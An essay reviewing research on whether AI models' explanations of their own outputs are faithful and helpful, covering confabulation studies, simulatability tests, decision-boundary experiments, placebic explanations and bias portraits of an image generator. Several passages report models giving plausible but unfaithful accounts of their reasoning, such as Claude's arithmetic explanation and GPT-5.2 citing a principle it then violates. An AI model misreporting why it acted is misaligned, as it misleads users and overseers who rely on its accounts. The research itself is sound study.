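People have reasons if anything does, but they often misreport what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned the position, and when asked directly whether it could have affected them, nearly all denied it.

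Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by relying on shared ideas about what would plausibly cause them, so their explanations are no better than an onlooker's. Anthropic has suggested something similar about how Claude explains its sums.

But the shoppers may have been partly right. Someone who says "the knit felt finer" has named a belief that may have led them to choose that pair. They missed that the pair's position had helped produce the belief, which made position a cause of the choice but not their reason for it.

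In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. These explanations seemed about as emotional, specific and certain as the ones participants gave for their real choices.

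Lindsey similarly led a model to accept an inserted word, "bread", as its own.

False explanations don't show that a model lacks reasons, though people sometimes argue that they do. Johansson's participants chose the first face, presumably because something about it appealed to them, even though they later confabulated an explanation. Their confabulations also show that a fluent, specific explanation is poor evidence that a person or a model is reporting a real reason.

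### Does anyone trace their own mechanism?

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, uses this similarity to defend models. Choi argues that critics who say language models can't explain themselves are asking for a trace of the activations behind an answer. People don't report which neurons fired when they explain a remark. They give considerations that would make the remark sensible, and Choi argues that a model can do the same. Choi ran no new experiments on people to support this argument.

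Choi's argument succeeds against the demand that a chatbot trace its activations before it can count as having a reason. A person can know that they went to the kitchen for a glass of water without knowing anything about neurons. But Choi counts a justification as correct when it fits the subject under discussion, which is the standard for a normative reason. When Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, its account fit the rules of arithmetic but didn't describe how it had added the numbers. Choi's argument therefore supports asking a chatbot for justifications, but leaves open whether the chatbot acted on them.

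The comparison also covers only some of the explanations people give for their actions. People misjudge causes they didn't notice, such as the position of the stockings they were choosing from, but they are often right about intentions they formed beforehand. If you write "buy milk" on a list and then go to the shop and buy it, you probably aren't inventing your reason for going. For a model, the nearest equivalent is a plan or instruction that was in its input before it acted.

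### Being bound by a reason

Another reply to Choi is that giving a reason both describes the past and commits the speaker. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), the philosopher Robert Brandom treats an assertion as a commitment to defend the claim and accept what follows from it. If an illustrator says "I drew a woman because I try to vary the people in my pictures", then draws the next ten doctors as men, the client can fairly object. The illustrator then has to change the pictures, explain the exception or take back the reason.

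Friedman and Duede discuss a related theory called mindshaping, which holds that people attribute beliefs and wishes to one another largely to make behaviour more predictable, because others will hold them to what they are supposed to believe. Babic and colleagues give an example of the same demand on institutions. A hospital that switches from treating the sickest patients first to treating the poorest first owes people an account of the switch, even if it ends up with a balanced group of patients.

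On this view, even a confabulated reason can matter, because it may govern what the speaker does next. There is some evidence of this in people. Johansson and colleagues reported in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014) that participants who had been handed the face they rejected were later more likely to choose it, so their false accounts of the first choice predicted the next one fairly well.

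A model's stated assumption can influence its later outputs within the same conversation, because the statement becomes part of the input. *Language Models as Agent Models* observes that text already in the context limits what the text's supposed author could plausibly believe and intend. A chatbot that has written "I assumed the hospital is in Kenya" will be more likely to have its characters pay in shillings. But a model can still contradict itself, as ChatGPT Voice did in Bulls-and-Cows.

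A stated assumption can influence a model's output without the model being committed to it. The sentence about Kenya might have affected the story just as much if the user had typed it. To look for something closer to commitment, a researcher could have the model state an assumption and then ask for something that conflicts with it, such as the price of the hospital's coffee in euros. A committed speaker would point out the conflict or withdraw the assumption before answering. Comparing these runs with ones in which the same sentence came from someone else would show whether the model treats its own statements differently.

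When a model writes "I try to vary the people in my pictures", its weights don't change, and many chat services start each conversation with an empty context. The statement therefore won't affect later conversations unless the service saves it in a memory or the developer uses it in training. The model may still behave consistently, but only because the same weights give it the same defaults. If the statement accurately describes one of those defaults, it will also be true of later conversations.

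It is also unclear who would be bound by a commitment. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, suggests that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". If so, its commitments would end with that memory. Keeling and Street (2026) defend the idea that the characters models simulate may have minds. They defend it against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that several models may help produce a single character in one conversation. If Birch is right, there may be no lasting speaker that a commitment could bind. The picture of the doctor is a simple example of the problem, because the chatbot that says "I'll vary the people from now on" isn't the model that draws them.

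The developer remains from one conversation to the next and can change both models. Babic and colleagues hold that when an algorithm's decision is unjustified, the people responsible for it are to blame. If a company states that its product varies the people it draws, users can test that claim on thousands of pictures and hold the company to it. They can't do that with the same statement from a chatbot whose conversation has ended.

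## Do stated assumptions help the people who read them?

A stated assumption can be useful even if the system that produced it had no reasons, depending on what the reader wants to do. Suppose a user asked an image model for a picture of a doctor and got a woman of about forty in a modern hospital. To change the picture, the user needs a note that describes it correctly, whether the image model, a captioning program or a person wrote the note.

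A publisher who plans to illustrate a medical textbook with the same generator wants to know who will appear in the next 200 pictures and whether the generator treats groups of people differently. An accurate note about one picture hardly helps. The publisher needs accurate statements about how often the generator draws each kind of person, or about what makes it do so.

### Judging explanations by their use

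*From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, argues that a model's explanations of its own decisions can be "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable". An explanation is actionable if it helps people make better-informed decisions and act on them.

Part of the case made by Herrewijnen and colleagues is that the usual tests of faithfulness work badly on language models. A common test removes the words that an explanation cites and checks whether the answer changes. But the same prompt can give different answers on different runs, and removing even a comma can change the answer. The model may also answer from what it learned in training rather than from the input, so removing the cited words changes nothing. Repeated runs and control edits can deal with the first two problems. In the third case, the test seems to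 have worked, because an answer that stays the same without the cited words probably didn't depend on them. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation.

One proposal is to treat explanations as arguments for a person to weigh. A medical system, for example, would present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

An explanation that sounds useful can still mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They also concede that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to bring back the requirement of faithfulness that they wanted to look beyond.

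That concession holds for only some uses. A developer who learns from a note that a login program uses MD5 can safely replace MD5, whatever led the model to choose it. But if the note also includes "because you mentioned an old server", and the developer stops mentioning the server to get better code, the developer is relying on a claim about what caused the model's choice, so that claim has to be faithful.

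### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Researchers can measure whether an explanation helps someone predict a model. They call the property counterfactual simulatability, because the reader has to simulate the model's answer to a changed question. A typical test works like this:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A predictor, which may be a person or another model, sees the question, the answer and a changed version of the question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed version.
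3. The predictor guesses again with the explanation in view.
4. The researchers put the changed question to the model and score both guesses.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%.

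One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. In one task, a model read a short description of a patient and judged whether the patient had heart disease. The second question in the pair described another patient who differed in one or two respects. Five models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the tested model's answer to the second question. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model gave the explanation. This is a normalized simulatability gain (NSG) of 11% to 37%.

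This is good evidence that explanations contain usable information about a model's behaviour, but most of that information doesn't seem to come from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, for example. Across the five families, the substitutes kept between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues attribute the rest to privileged access. However, they didn't compare each model with a near-identical model, which in earlier work predicted a model's behaviour about as well as the model predicted its own.

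Explanations can also mislead readers. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected the model to continue again, and would have had no hint that the pedestrians' sex mattered.

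In a task about predicting people's incomes, changing someone's education or occupation made the explanations more misleading, but changing sensitive attributes (sex, race or age) didn't. The moral dilemmas had the lowest average NSG of the seven tasks, at 6%, compared with 43% for diagnosing diabetes.

No explanation can make random output predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor who knew Qwen3 32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 78%, because the model doesn't always give the same answer. The limit would be tighter for an image generator that draws women in half its pictures of doctors, because even a reader who understood it perfectly could guess the next doctor's sex correctly only half the time.

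### People gain less than models do

The predictors in that study were language models, but the readers of a stated assumption are usually people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested both people and language models as predictors. The yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, required some general knowledge. With explanations, a weaker model's accuracy as a predictor rose by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger model's by about 15.

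The 28 human participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of that increase may have come from seeing each question a second time when they got the explanation.

Participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question. One explanation mentioned that American schools offer free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant who had first guessed correctly took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, and switched to a wrong prediction.

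*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared kinds of explanation on a reading task. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
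|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

A separate program selected the sentence in the second row by changing parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer. Presenting that sentence after the stiff template "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" was several times as useful as the explanation the model gave after answering. Having a language model rewrite the selected evidence more fluently removed most of the benefit. A developer who wants annotations to help with prediction therefore has reason to prefer a plain report of measured influences to a well-written account.

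Reasoning written first has an advantage partly because it involves reading the passage carefully. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task, and less from information about the particular model. Their January study found no clear difference between the two kinds of self-explanation, so the large gap found in June may depend on the reading task.

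The June study had no human participants. In the January study, the model used as a judge agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. So large gains for model predictors don't show that users will gain much.

### What would have changed the answer?

An explanation can also describe a change that would have led to a different result, such as "I would have drawn a man if the prompt had said 'surgeon'." Such annotations are attractive because they show the user what to edit, and anyone can test them by making the edit.

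*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that models are bad at identifying how an input must change to alter their own judgement. The researchers asked seven models to judge, for example, whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, and then to alter its description so that their judgement would change. Each description had only a few features with a limited range of values, so the researchers could collect a model's judgement of every possible house and find the smallest change that would have worked.

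When the models could make any change, the altered descriptions nearly always reversed their judgements, but the changes were far larger than necessary. When asked to make a house expensive enough, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in 46% of cases. Such an explanation is like telling a user that the doctor would have been a man if the prompt had asked for "a bearded man called Robert", which is true but doesn't show where the model's judgement changes.

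When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little. In a task about people's incomes, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest working change only 15% of the time. Their judgements were stable enough for a fair test. In a check on Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt.

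These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the remedy doesn't depend on better ones, because a system can run the edited prompt before showing the suggestion to the user.

### Explanations that say nothing

People sometimes accept explanations that contain no information, which psychologists call placebic explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which Eiband and colleagues added explanations to a system that recommended healthy choices. Empty explanations increased people's trust in the system, as real ones did.

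In their own experiment, 189 people practised choosing the age at which someone should start claiming a US state pension. After each attempt, one group saw only the right answer, another also got an empty explanation, and a third got an informative one. One empty explanation was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", which added nothing because participants already knew that 70 was the best age. The informative version explained that people with long lives should file later to increase their monthly payments.

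On a later test without help, the group with informative explanations was wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for the group with empty ones and 2.87 for the group with none. Shymanski and colleagues also found that people with empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice than people with none. But the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, so a satisfaction survey can miss the difference between a useful explanation and an empty one. The same caution applies to the PaCC user study because it measured how much control people felt they had.

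"I made the doctor a woman because it suited the scene" is about as uninformative as the sentence about filing at 70, but it might still raise trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study with 213 participants, people trusted a system more when it gave explanations, whether as pictures, rules or sentences. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that users' trust in answers didn't always match the answers' quality.

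An explanation's omissions can matter as much as its contents. *How do I fool you?* (2019) gave 41 domain experts different explanations of the same system. Some explanations led the experts to trust a system they would otherwise have found untrustworthy, and their trust seemed to depend mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. A selective list of assumptions could have the same effect.

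### Accepting wrong answers

Trust does harm when it leads people to accept mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four of which were right. Each group had 25 people.

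| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The last column shows how well people told right answers from wrong ones. People shown arguments for and against the answer did well on this measure and accepted the fewest wrong answers. Sarkar had recommended that chatbots give arguments on both sides instead of explaining themselves, and this result supports that part of the proposal.

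Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that the full reasoning and the one-sided argument persuade people without informing them. People who saw the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw both sides did, and they accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of wrong answers, but by less than four percentage points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

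The finding about perceived helpfulness is more relevant to stated assumptions. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written that argument after seeing R1's answer. Readers preferred another model's justification to the text R1 had produced on the way to its answer, and they mistook that justification for an account of R1's process.

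Explanations can clearly help in some settings. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. A language model's explanations raised people's agreement with correct AI answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. People also recovered from more of the wrong AI answers (47.5%, up from 27.5%). One plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check an argument, while a hard physics problem doesn't. If so, a note about what a picture shows is safer than a note about the generator's reasons, because users can check the first against the picture beside it but have nothing to check the second against.

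### A portrait instead of a note

For the textbook publisher, a note on each picture is an awkward way to learn about the generator. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, summarise many pictures in one portrait:

1. Generate more than 1,000 pictures from a prompt such as "a doctor".
2. Discard those with no visible face or with the head turned or tilted, then rotate and scale the rest until the eyes line up.
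3. For each position in the frame, take the median colour value across all the pictures.

They did this for 40 prompts with the image model Stable Diffusion XL. A classifier labelled 34 of the 40 portraits as men, including the doctor. People in the portraits for criminal and marginalised groups had darker skin than those in the portraits for white-collar jobs.

Ding and colleagues tested whether the public could read the portraits by showing them to 150 people. Another 141 people saw a table with the share of each gender and the average skin tone for each prompt. Both groups noticed the main patterns and came away trusting AI less. On a five-point scale, agreement that AI systems treat all groups equally fell from 3.39 to 2.64 overall. People spent an average of 56 seconds on the portraits and 83 on the table.

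The portraits were therefore quicker to read, and the study found no significant loss of understanding, but it didn't show that they were clearer. According to the supplement to *GLEaN*, people rated the table slightly higher for clarity, though the difference missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance. The study also didn't include notes on individual pictures, so it doesn't show whether those notes or the portraits work better.

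A portrait also doesn't show how strong a default is, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that one spot in the frame has a brightness of 40 in every picture of a man and 200 in every picture of a woman. The median is 40 whether 51% or 96% of the pictures show men. An average would be about 118 in the first case and 46 in the second, but averages make blurrier portraits. Real pictures vary more than this, but two generators whose defaults differ greatly in strength could still produce similar faces. Printing the percentage under each portrait would show the difference.

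Ding and colleagues also warn that a portrait shown without context could reinforce the stereotype it was meant to expose. A face labelled "a felon" needs a caption saying that it summarises a model's pictures and not real people.

### One picture, three wordings

Return to the invented generator that draws women in 30% of its pictures of "a doctor at work", and suppose that it has just drawn one. A designer could annotate the picture in three ways:

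| Wording | Evidence it needs | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "The picture shows a woman. Your prompt didn't specify." | The prompt and the picture | Correct this picture |
| "This prompt usually gives a man (70 of 100 runs)." | A count of many runs | Predict later pictures and compare groups |
| "I chose a woman because I try to vary the people I draw." | Experiments on what caused this picture and this sentence | Predict how the system will respond to other prompts |

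"The picture shows" is cheap, and the user can catch its mistakes by looking.

To support a statement that begins "This prompt usually gives", the developer has to count the outputs for that exact prompt and repeat the count after every update. In this example, the statement also gives the user information they would never guess from the picture.

An explanation of the form "I chose this because" needs much more evidence. Researchers would have to find an instruction or internal state that represents the aim of varying the people depicted, and show that removing it changes the picture. The explanation could still be a lucky guess, so they would also have to check that the explanation changes when the aim does.

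In some products, a developer could replace that sentence with one that is easier to support. If a language model added "a woman" to the prompt, the note could read "Our system added 'a woman' to your prompt before drawing." The saved prompt would confirm this, and a same-noise comparison would show whether the words changed the image.
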